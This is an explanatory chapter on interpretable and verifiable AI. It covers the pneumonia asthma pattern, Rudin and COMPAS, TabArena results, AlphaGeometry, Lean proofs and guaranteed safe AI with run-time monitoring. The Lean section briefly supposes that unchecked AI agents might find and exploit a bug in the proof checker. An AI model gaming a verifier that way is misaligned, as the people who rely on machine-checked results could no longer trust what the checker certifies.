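This is a founder's account of a business that failed, and it may understate other problems, such as finding enough paying customers. But it suggests that the company had come to see the script as a limitation. It also points to an expense that benchmarks don't measure. Because Woebot's makers wanted to call it a treatment, they had to pay for the evidence that regulators require of treatments. A general-purpose chatbot that makes no medical claims can talk to the same people without going through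 that process.

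## Interpretable models for decisions about people

A program can learn a readable model from past cases, as it would a neural network, if the model stays simple enough to inspect. Nobody has to write the rules, which was the work that wore down XCON's engineers. These models also give a clearer test of whether people will give up capability for safety. In the best-known case, a 1990s study of pneumonia, researchers gave up some accuracy because they did not trust a model they could not read.

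### The asthma pattern

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia has to decide whether to treat the patient at home or in hospital. In slides about the study, Caruana (2017) says low-risk patients take antibiotics at home and call if they don't feel better, while high-risk patients are admitted. About 10% of pneumonia patients die.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues applied eight statistical and machine-learning methods to hospital records. They built each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Their main measure was how often a model was wrong about the patients it predicted would survive, since a doctor might send those patients home. Overall accuracy would have been a poor guide, because a model that predicted that everyone would survive would be right about 90% of the time. *The use of misclassification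 costs to learn rule based decision support models* also makes the point that, in this kind of decision, the most accurate model may still miss too many of the patients in danger.

Rich Caruana, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained neural networks for the project, and they predicted deaths best. Another method learned if-then rules from the same records. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

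Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the records, pneumonia patients with asthma had a below-average death rate. Hospitals treated them as emergencies, often sending them straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk by Caruana, points out that the pattern was true of the records. But sending a patient home because of it would have been dangerous, since the patient would then lose the care that had produced the pattern.

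The neural network had learned from the same records, so it had very probably picked up the same pattern. Testing it on more patients would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals. Those hospitals had rushed people with asthma into intensive care, so a network that rated asthma as protective would have scored better on the test.

The researchers could have tried to correct the network for asthma, but Caruana worried that it might have learned other harmful patterns that the rules had not revealed. The team chose logistic regression instead, a standard statistical method that gives each variable a single weight. This was a precaution, as the network never harmed a patient and nobody measured how many deaths it would have caused. Unlike the makers of MYCIN, who wanted explanations mainly so that doctors would accept the program, this team knowingly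 chose a less accurate model because it was safer.

### One curve per variable

Caruana later helped to develop a method that might have spared the team this choice. Statisticians in the 1980s had invented generalized additive models, which give each variable its own curve and add up the results. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also includes selected pairs of variables:

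log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. The constant β₀ sets the baseline, xᵢ is the value of one variable, such as the patient's age, and fᵢ is the curve that turns this value into points of risk. This curve can take any shape, whereas in logistic regression it must be a straight line. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of variables whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a doctor can view it as a coloured grid.

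Microsoft distributes a version of this method as the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. The training program builds each variable's curve by adding up many tiny decision trees. Each tree uses only that variable and corrects a little of the remaining error, and the program cycles through the variables repeatedly. It then looks for pairs of variables that would reduce the error further.

In the pneumonia model, the curve for age shows that risk is low and nearly flat from 18 to about 50, then rises, steeply in old age, and levels off among the very oldest patients. A straight line would have to add the same risk between 20 and 30 as between 70 and 80. A doctor can easily read the curve, compare it with experience, and ask about any bump that looks wrong.

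A doctor can also see how the model reached a particular prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. A patient's age adds 0.8, a poor blood test adds 0.6, and asthma subtracts 0.4. The total is −1.2, or a 23% risk. If the doctors decide that the asthma term reflects past treatment, they can set it to zero without changing the rest of the model, and the patient's risk becomes 31%.

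Editing the finished model in this way is safer than deleting asthma from the data before training. Without that variable, the model might attach part of the same pattern to something associated with asthma, such as a drug the patient takes, where it would be harder to spot. Caruana, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, argues that doctors could now find and remove the patterns that had kept the more complex models out of use. The additive model also linked a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death, a pattern nobody had noticed in the 1990s.

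The usual measure of accuracy for such models is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Caruana and colleagues tested the additive models on the pneumonia records and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

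| Model | AUROC, death from pneumonia | AUROC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine hundreds of decision trees that mix many variables, which makes them black boxes in practice. The additive model with pairs was more accurate than both on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees on readmission. According to the AAAS summary, it was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. If so, the team's earlier switch to logistic regression had lowered AUROC by about 0.015, and the additive model made up that loss while remaining readable.

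These results come from the people who developed the method and cover only two datasets. The readmission model also had nearly 4,000 variables. A doctor can look up the few that matter most for one patient, but nobody will check 4,000 curves for another misleading pattern like the one for asthma. Readability also helps only if the reader knows what to expect. Any doctor would question the asthma pattern, but an equally misleading curve for an obscure blood test might look reasonable.

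### Rudin's argument and the COMPAS evidence

Caruana and colleagues accepted that accuracy and intelligibility often conflict, and offered their method as a way to reduce the conflict. The Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), calling it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off. Rudin's claim mainly concerned tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, with each column recording something clear, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin argued that on such data, logistic regression or a short list of rules often does about as well as a neural network once someone has prepared the variables carefully.

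The theoretical part of the argument is that when data are noisy, many different models fit them almost equally well. If that set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one, though this is not guaranteed. Rudin conceded that readable models may take considerable computation and expert time to build. In Jan Leike's terms, using such models would replace a performance tax with a development tax.

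Rudin also criticized the common alternative of keeping the black box and adding a second program to explain it. The explanation can't match the black box in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a person whose loan or parole is at stake can't tell which group they are in.

Rudin's most prominent evidence came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its full version uses up to 137 pieces of information, and its owner keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores and later arrests for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, which allowed outsiders to test the tool.

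Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with other models in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a simple linear model that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. A more flexible model with seven variables did no better.

Rudin and colleagues' CORELS program produces even simpler models by searching for the best possible short list of rules. One of its lists predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS.

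The comparison reflects badly on COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because COMPAS is secret but not necessarily complex, and it may just be a mediocre model. The result with the flexible model is more useful because it suggests that the available variables add little predictive information beyond age and criminal record. A complex model has little advantage over a simple one when most of the outcome is unpredictable.

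The rule list is also easier to challenge because people can read it. Its first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, regardless of his record. A defence lawyer can read that rule and object to it, but would struggle to object to a similar pattern spread across 137 inputs, or even to notice that a clerk had mistyped one of them. But the data record arrests, so if police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same behaviour, even a clear rule will repeat that difference.

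### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had assumed the opposite. Its 2016 call for proposals for its explainable AI programme included a chart of performance against explainability. Deep learning had the highest performance and the lowest explainability, and decision trees were at the other end. The programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid research teams to make systems more explainable while keeping their performance high.

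Rudin reprinted the chart as a fictional depiction of the trade-off, since its axes had no units and no experiment had produced its points. Rudin also objected to the habit of comparing the newest neural networks with decision-tree methods from the 1980s, when much better ways of building small trees had since become available. This was a fair criticism of the chart. However, much of DARPA's programme dealt with images, video and systems that act, where the raw inputs are pixels rather than meaningful columns, and Rudin's evidence from court records says little about those. (Rudin's group also worked on neural networks for images that people could read.)

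DARPA's managers later moved some way towards Rudin's view. In *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program: A retrospective* (2021), David Gunning and colleagues still described a natural tension between performance and explainability. But they reported that some systems had performed better after being trained to produce explanations, perhaps because the explanations gave them extra information to learn from. They said it remained unclear when this would happen.

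The programme also tested explanations on users, which the MYCIN group's survey of doctors could not do. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations helped them do better only on tasks hard enough that they needed help, and complicated explanations could make them do worse. So even a faithful explanation can fail if it takes too much effort to use.

### A test on 51 datasets

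Two or three well-chosen datasets cannot show whether readable models are generally less accurate. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 tabular datasets from earlier research and kept 51, discarding duplicates, artificial data and other unsuitable datasets. They then trained 16 kinds of model on those 51, including the EBM.

The benchmark gave the EBM a fair test. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to try, and the benchmark tested up to 200 combinations for each tunable model. The EBM also benefited slightly from an error that let its longest training runs exceed the one-hour limit.

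TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. Each dataset works like a match between every pair of models, and the one with the lower error wins. If a model is d points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000 by definition.

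In June 2025 the EBM scored 1292, compared with 1489 for CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, and 1569 for the leader, a neural network called RealMLP. With a gap of 277 points, the EBM would be expected to lose to RealMLP on about 83% of datasets. By October 2026 the leader was Kumo-Tabular at 1957 and the EBM had 1254, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). With that gap of 703 points, the EBM would be expected to lose to the leader on 98% of datasets.

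| Model | Elo, June 2025 | Expected wins against the EBM | Elo, October 2026 | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1292 | – | 1254 | – |
| CatBoost | 1489 | 76% | 1400 | 70% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 80% | 1411 | 71% |
| RealMLP | 1569 | 83% | 1476 | 78% |
| Kumo-Tabular | – | – | 1957 | 98% |

The EBM's gaps to the older black boxes shrank, from 197 points to 146 for CatBoost and by some amount for LightGBM and RealMLP as well. This probably doesn't mean that the EBM improved. By October 2026 the leaderboard had 99 entries, and strong newcomers can change the distances between older models because each model's Elo rating is a single number fitted to all its matches. A new kind of model had also taken over the top of the table. RealMLP, the winner in 2025, would now lose to Kumo-Tabular on 94% of datasets.

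The new leaders are tabular foundation models. Their developers train a large neural network in advance on an enormous number of tables, many of them artificial. A hospital gives the network data on its past patients and their outcomes, along with data on a new patient, and the network predicts the new patient's outcome without separate training on the hospital's data. It produces no formula for the hospital to inspect. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the German developer Prior Labs, ranks the company's own model first on several benchmarks. Every method in TabArena's top ten at the time was either a tabular foundation model or a system that automatically tunes and combines many models.

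The lag formula assumes that a safer design benefits from its rivals' progress, but the EBM trains from scratch on each dataset, so it gains nothing from the pretraining that improved the best models. Boosted trees have the same problem, which is why the EBM kept pace with them while both fell behind. On the October 2026 leaderboard, the EBM had missed the largest improvement in its field, though someone may find a way to use a foundation model to improve its curves.

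The EBM's ratings in the table may also overstate how well a readable model performs. They are for a version that combines the predictions of several EBMs with different settings, and several sets of curves are harder to read than one. Without combining, the EBM's rating in June 2025 was 1236. Plain linear and logistic regression rated far lower than either version, at 988 in October 2026, even after tuning and combining.

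CatBoost's lead over the EBM also depended on the type of prediction. In October 2026, it was 371 points on the 13 of the 51 datasets that involve predicting a quantity, such as a price, but only 98 points on the 38 that involve predicting a category. A 98-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%. Most of the decisions in this section depend on predicting a category, such as whether a patient will die or whether a defendant will be arrested.

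TabArena does not fully test Rudin's claim that simple models can match complex ones after people have worked on the variables, because Erickson and colleagues deliberately left that work out. The benchmark also included no short rule lists. But it is strong evidence that the most accurate model will usually be a black box for someone who runs a standard program on the data as they are.

### What an Elo gap means for a patient

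Elo counts only which model wins, so a 98% loss rate can come from small differences in performance. A model that beats another by 0.0001 on every dataset gets the same credit as one that wins by 0.1.

TabArena's "improvability" score better shows the size of the difference. It is the percentage by which the best model's error on each dataset is lower than the given model's. The EBM's average rose from 14.4% in June 2025 to 20.6% in October 2026, while CatBoost's rose from 7.6% to 16.7%. If an EBM has an AUROC of 0.85, its error is 0.15. Reducing that by 20.6% gives an error of 0.119 and an AUROC of 0.881. A model expected to lose 98% of the time might therefore be about 0.03 behind in AUROC, even compared with whichever of the 99 entries happened to do best on the dataset.

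Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, compared eight foundation models with boosted trees, including the widely used XGBoost, on eight clinical datasets. The best foundation model, TabFM, had an average AUROC of 0.914, and XGBoost averaged 0.911. On TabArena's classification tasks, TabFM averaged 0.867 and XGBoost averaged 0.860. TabFM's Elo rating there implies that it should beat XGBoost about 92% of the time.

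| Clinical dataset | Patients or records | XGBoost | TabFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 270 | 0.885 | 0.909 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Seriously ill hospital patients (SUPPORT2) | 9,105 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 26,538 | 0.819 | 0.811 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | 30,000 | 0.792 | 0.771 |

TabFM did better on the small datasets and XGBoost on the two large ones. This is partly because Cannistraci and Vogt gave TabFM no more than 3,000 past patients to learn from, while XGBoost could use about 18,000 from MIMIC-III. They were studying how to shrink foundation models and did not need to get the best performance from them. With the whole dataset, TabFM might have beaten XGBoost on intensive care too. On heart disease, the scores varied by about 0.03 or more from one random division of the patients to another, more than the difference between the models.

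Their main finding gives Rudin some indirect support. They replaced half of the layers in each foundation model with a simple linear calculation, and the typical drop in AUROC was at most 0.002. Predicting from tables seems to need much less complexity than these networks contain, though the smaller networks were still black boxes.

Cannistraci and Vogt did not test the EBM or logistic regression, so any accuracy lost by using a readable model on these patients has to be inferred. On TabArena's category tasks, the EBM was 63 points behind XGBoost in October 2026, which means it beats XGBoost about 41% of the time. If XGBoost is within a few thousandths of the best model on clinical data, the EBM is probably not far behind. A direct comparison on the same patients would be more convincing.

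Benchmarks may also overstate the leading models' advantage in hospitals. Most tests draw the training and test patients from the same pool, but a hospital uses a model on later patients, often from places that supplied no data. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still led on datasets that test these conditions, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals when datasets with more than 100,000 rows were excluded. Even these tests can reveal the asthma problem only if the new hospital treats people with asthma differently.

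A loss of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC could still matter to a hospital that sorts thousands of patients a year. But the hospital has to weigh that loss against the chance that the black box contains a pattern like the one for asthma, which could cause deaths by sending a whole group of high-risk patients home. Because this risk is harder to measure than the loss in AUROC, a buyer who looks only at benchmark scores will tend to undervalue interpretability.

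### Simple scores still in use

The pneumonia project also produced the Pneumonia Severity Index, which became far more widely used than any of the project's machine-learning models. Michael Fine, a physician and one of Cooper's co-authors, led the team that published the index in 1997. They derived it from data on 14,199 patients, the same number as in Cooper's study. The index turns a statistical model into whole-number points that a doctor can add up.

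A man starts with one point for each year of his age, and a woman with her age minus ten. The doctor adds 30 points for cancer, 20 for confusion, 20 for very fast breathing, and so on through a list of about 20 items that does not include asthma. A 70-year-old man with fast breathing and a high level of urea in his blood scores 70 + 20 + 20 = 110, which puts him in the fourth of five risk classes and normally means he is admitted to hospital.

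Studies in several countries have found that using the index improves care, and American guidelines from 2019 recommend it alongside the doctor's own judgment. Its main competitor, CURB-65, is even simpler. It gives one point each for confusion, high urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or older. The index is better at predicting who will die and identifies slightly more patients as low-risk, but a doctor can remember CURB-65 without looking it up. Some doctors evidently accept less accuracy to save a minute at the bedside, even when both models are interpretable.

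Unlike the EBM, these scores need no software or contract, and a hospital in another country can adopt them from a journal article. A score on a card also fits easily into doctors' existing work, which MYCIN did not. It needs far less upkeep than XCON's rules, since age and breathing rate mean the same thing from year to year.

American courts use similar scores alongside products like COMPAS. The philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment, which helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. It uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record, such as previous convictions and missed court dates, and its point values are public. New Jersey adopted it statewide in 2017, when it largely abandoned cash bail. In lending, another field with tabular data, American law gives simple models some protection by requiring lenders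 to tell people why they were refused credit.

Publishing the weights behind pretrial scores has not ended the argument over them. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American organisation, had long promoted risk assessment as a replacement for cash bail, but it withdrew its support in 2020. It argued that the tools rely on records shaped by racial inequality in policing and the courts. That objection applies as much to a score based on nine published factors as to one with a secret formula.

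## Symbolic reasoning and machine-checked proof

A doctor can add up a pneumonia score because someone has already recorded the patient's condition as a list of facts. Ordinary language, photographs and mathematical arguments don't come as lists, and neural networks handle them far better than hand-written rules do. But networks make mistakes that are hard to trace. Some researchers therefore build what they call neurosymbolic systems, which connect a network to explicit symbols, rules or logic that can check its answers or block bad ones.

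### Ways to join a network to logic

Engineers can build logic into training by penalising a network whenever its outputs break a rule. MYCIN once accepted amniotic fluid from a male patient, and a network that reads medical records could make a similar mistake. Suppose it gives a patient a 90% chance of being male and a 20% chance of being pregnant. Treating the two estimates as independent, the chance that they break the rule against pregnant men is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. One common penalty, the semantic loss, is then

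−ln(1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.20

The training program adds this penalty to the network's ordinary error and adjusts the network to reduce the total. If the estimated chance of pregnancy drops to 1%, the penalty falls to about 0.009. The safety claim is only that the network will break known rules less often. The rule applies only during training, so the finished network can still break it on an unusual patient.

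Other systems divide the work while they run. A network suggests a promising step, and a symbolic engine applies fixed rules of inference to work out what follows. Only the engine can add to the argument, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't introduce a false step.

A language model can also translate a question into a formal language and pass it to a solver or a proof checker. To schedule a university's exams, the model might write out the constraints (no student can sit two exams at once, no room can hold more people than it has seats) and have the solver search for a timetable. Any timetable the solver finds is certain to satisfy the constraints as written, but if the model left out the extra time that some students get, the timetable may not allow for it.

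### Marcus's case and the replies

Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs such hybrids. In their 2023 paper promoting Cyc, Lenat and Marcus compared language models to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, the fast and automatic part of human thinking. They argued that trustworthy AI also needs something like System 2, which is slow and deliberate. One of their examples is the pair of sentences "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences look alike, but all Swedes share one king and not one mother. Formal logic has to write the two differently, so a logical engine can't confuse them.

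Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that an inference engine runs much too slowly on a logic expressive enough to capture anything people can say in English, and that most symbolic systems use a simpler logic instead. They said that Cyc had workarounds for this.

The obvious reply is that the argument relied on errors that proved temporary. In 2023 ChatGPT could write that Romeo commits suicide and then, when asked whether he dies during the play, answer that there was no way to know. Later language models stopped making most such mistakes without any logical engine, as one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson.

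Marcus has since argued that language models that write and run computer code are neurosymbolic, so their success would vindicate his view. By that definition, hybrids have prevailed, because nearly every leading AI product in 2026 can run code. But the definition is too broad to support the original criticism that networks cannot reason reliably on their own. Mathematics competitions are a better test of that claim, because some entrants used formal systems and others wrote ordinary prose.

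### AlphaGeometry's loop

Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University published AlphaGeometry in *Nature* in January 2024. The system proves geometry theorems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students.

To prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine first derives every fact it can from the given ones, using a list of geometric rules and some algebra on angles, ratios and lengths. If the goal is among those facts, the program stops. Otherwise, a language model proposes an addition to the diagram, such as D, the midpoint of BC. This gives the engine BD = CD, and the triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD. Since AB = AC, all three pairs of sides match, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. On a harder problem,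 the engine might still not reach the goal, and the language model would propose another point.

The division of labour makes sense because one could add infinitely many points, and no rule identifies which will help. Trinh's team trained the language model to guess well without using any human proofs. They generated random diagrams, had the engine derive true statements about them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Whenever a proof used a point that the theorem did not mention, the model had an example of a useful addition. The process produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, of which around 9 million involved such a point.

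The team tested the system on 30 Olympiad problems from 2000 to 2022.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, a general language model | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine without the language model | 14 |
| The engine with hand-written advice on which points to add | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 |

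The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older methods. Shiven Sinha and colleagues reran Wu's method a few months later and found that it solved 15 of the problems. When they combined it with the kind of rule-based engine AlphaGeometry used, the two together solved 21 on an ordinary laptop, without a neural network. So the language model added a good deal, but less than it appears from the table.

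DeepMind promoted AlphaGeometry as a very capable program. General language models were nearly useless on olympiad geometry problems at the time, so AlphaGeometry, whose every step a person could check, was also the strongest design available. Its alignment tax was negative, at least within a subject narrow enough to have a complete list of rules.

### Prose against formal proof at the Olympiad

Most mathematics has no such list, so DeepMind built a second system, AlphaProof, on Lean, a general language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. At each point in a proof, Lean displays what remains to be shown. AlphaProof's network proposes a next step, Lean accepts or rejects it, and the system searches through the possibilities. DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning on tens of millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean, rewarding it whenever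 Lean accepted a complete proof. The translations did not have to be faithful, because a mistranslated problem could usually still serve as practice.

In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six Olympiad problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and some proofs took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

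A year later, systems that wrote proofs in prose caught up. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Both used language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limits. Harmonic, an American start-up, also solved five of the six problems, with formally checked proofs. Its system, Aristotle, drafted arguments in informal mathematics before formalising them, so it too depended on a language model's ability to reason in prose.

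Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores in July 2026, and each was called the first to achieve one. Huawei entered an agent built for the contest. According to a trade report by Zhong (2026), *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*, the agent turns each problem into a formal representation, reasons through many steps while going back to verify intermediate results, and calls outside tools to do symbolic calculations and draw diagrams. That makes it a hybrid, though the report mentions no proof checker. Xiaohongshu, the social media company known abroad as RedNote, entered a large language model, dots-note-3.0.

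| Year | Entrant | Form of reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal proof | 28 of 42 points |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Prose | 35 points each |
| 2025 | Harmonic's Aristotle | Formal proof, drafted informally | 5 of 6 problems |
| 2026 | Huawei's Xiaoyi agent | Language model with symbolic tools | 42 points |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | Large language model | 42 points |

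Formal systems led in 2024 but had lost that lead by 2025. The 2025 results contradict the strong version of Marcus's criticism, because a network working alone in prose did as well as one paired with a proof checker. They also suggest that using formal proof reduced performance on these problems little or not at all. Formal proof did require translation and more time.

### What Lean guarantees

Judges can read six Olympiad solutions in an afternoon, but they can't keep up with the research AI now produces. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, some with Lean proofs. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards one of the theorems, and she found the paper too badly written to read without help from AI.

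Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The kernel applies the same test whoever wrote the proof. This matters for safety because people can accept a proof from an AI system without trusting the system's honesty or competence.

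Until recently, this assurance took an enormous amount of work. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example from the theory of algorithms. A well-known proof comes down to a single formula, and on paper it is obvious that a computer can evaluate the formula quickly. In Lean, someone has to prove this for a Turing machine, the simple imaginary computer that the theory uses, and the proof is long and tedious. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post, asked in it why OpenAI had no Lean proof of one of its October results. OpenAI released one before the post appeared, and Fortnow added that readers could perhaps ignore the whole post.

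AI had removed much of the labour. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 100,000 lines for each page. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise the solution in Lean, so the check added 19% to the time.

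In November 2026 AI systems settled a major question about the limits of calculation. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, each is a sum with one term for every way of picking one number from each row and column. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 quintillion terms, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a claim that mathematicians write as VP ≠ VNP.

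Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table with additions and multiplications takes at least

2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

operations, where Ω hides a constant factor. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), puts the Lean versions at 73,000 lines for Anthropic and 440,000 for OpenAI. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, judged that Lean certified the proofs to a level considerably beyond what a journal would normally demand.

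Lean cannot check whether a theorem means what people think it means. If a programmer defines a "safe dose" of a drug as more than 10 milligrams and, through a typing error, less than 5, no dose meets both conditions, so Lean would accept a proof that every safe dose cures cancer. Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. For whole numbers that can't be negative, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula can look familiar but behave differently. Readers commenting on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* thought a misstated theorem was a more likely cause of failure than a bug in Lean itself, though one thought an unchecked swarm of AI agents might find and exploit a bug.

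A company can embarrass itself by announcing more than it has proved. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both said that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a standard type of logic puzzle must take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covered a weaker theorem than the one it had announced. Anthropic's paper disclosed that AI models had compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Neither fact is a reason to doubt the theorems that Lean accepted. But Lean can't check whether its proof matches the printed one, and copies of one model are poor substitutes for an independent reader in making that comparison because they may share the same misunderstanding.

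A reader who wants to know what Anthropic proved about the permanent can skip most of the 73,000 lines and study the final statement and the definitions it uses, which is much less work than checking the proof. They also have to avoid reading too much into the statement. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the more famous P ≠ NP, but Fortnow points out that it doesn't settle whether P equals NP, or even a weaker version of that question for ordinary computers.

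A mathematician can be confident in a Lean proof that no one has read, but still has to work through the argument to understand *why* the theorem is true. MYCIN, by contrast, let doctors read each rule but gave them no assurance that the rules were right.

People had to write XCON's rules, but neural networks can write Lean, so each improvement in the leading models makes formal proof cheaper. Symbolic methods lost almost everywhere as a way of building AI, but they are thriving in mathematics, probably mainly because neural networks can now write the proofs and supply the ideas. Leading developers also have their own reason to use these methods, because a proof checker provides a reliable reward for training as well as assurance for the public.

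### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this arrangement from theorems to actions in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in every situation the model allows, or that the probability of failure is below some limit.

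Consider an AI controller for an electricity grid. The world model would cover power stations, lines, demand and possible faults, and the specification might be

P(blackout within a year | controller, world model) ≤ 0.0001

The guarantee requires a *certificate*, which ARIA's *Funded projects* describes as an efficiently checkable argument that the controller, combined with the world model, satisfies the specification. Nobody has to understand the controller itself, which could be a large neural network.

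Engineers have used one kind of certificate, the Lyapunov function, for over a century. Suppose a power grid should run at 50 hertz, x is how far it has drifted, and the Lyapunov function is V(x) = x². If the controller halves the drift every second, V falls to a quarter of its value in that time, so the grid returns to 50 hertz from any starting point in the model. The checker only has to confirm that V always falls. Finding a suitable V by hand would be hopeless for a real grid, so researchers train a neural network to find one and use a small, trusted program to check it, the same division of labour as in AlphaGeometry.

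The difficulty is the world model. Mathematical objects are specified by their definitions, but a model of a power grid has to account for squirrels, ice storms and maintenance errors. If the modellers leave out a way for a line to fail, the grid can still lose power even though the proof is valid. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among the approaches worth pursuing, but acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws remain challenging to construct. A system that advises patients or negotiates with people would need a model of human bodies or human behaviour, and nobody knows how to write one with the precision a proof requires.

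Learning the model from data doesn't remove the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that good predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe to rely on. A mistake in what the system observes or remembers can lead to an unsafe decision, and the mistake can persist when the model learns from the results. For example, a model that forecasts demand accurately on 364 days of the year could still be wrong on the one day there is a storm.

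Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting require, and that where possible it should err on the side of allowing too many possibilities. If demand will be between 35 and 45 gigawatts, a model that allows anything from 30 to 50 still supports a sound proof. The programme thesis of the British project described below adds run-time monitoring, in which the system compares what it observes with what the model allows and hands over to a simpler backup controller if they conflict. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model, measure how far it departs from the real environment, and correct it as they go.

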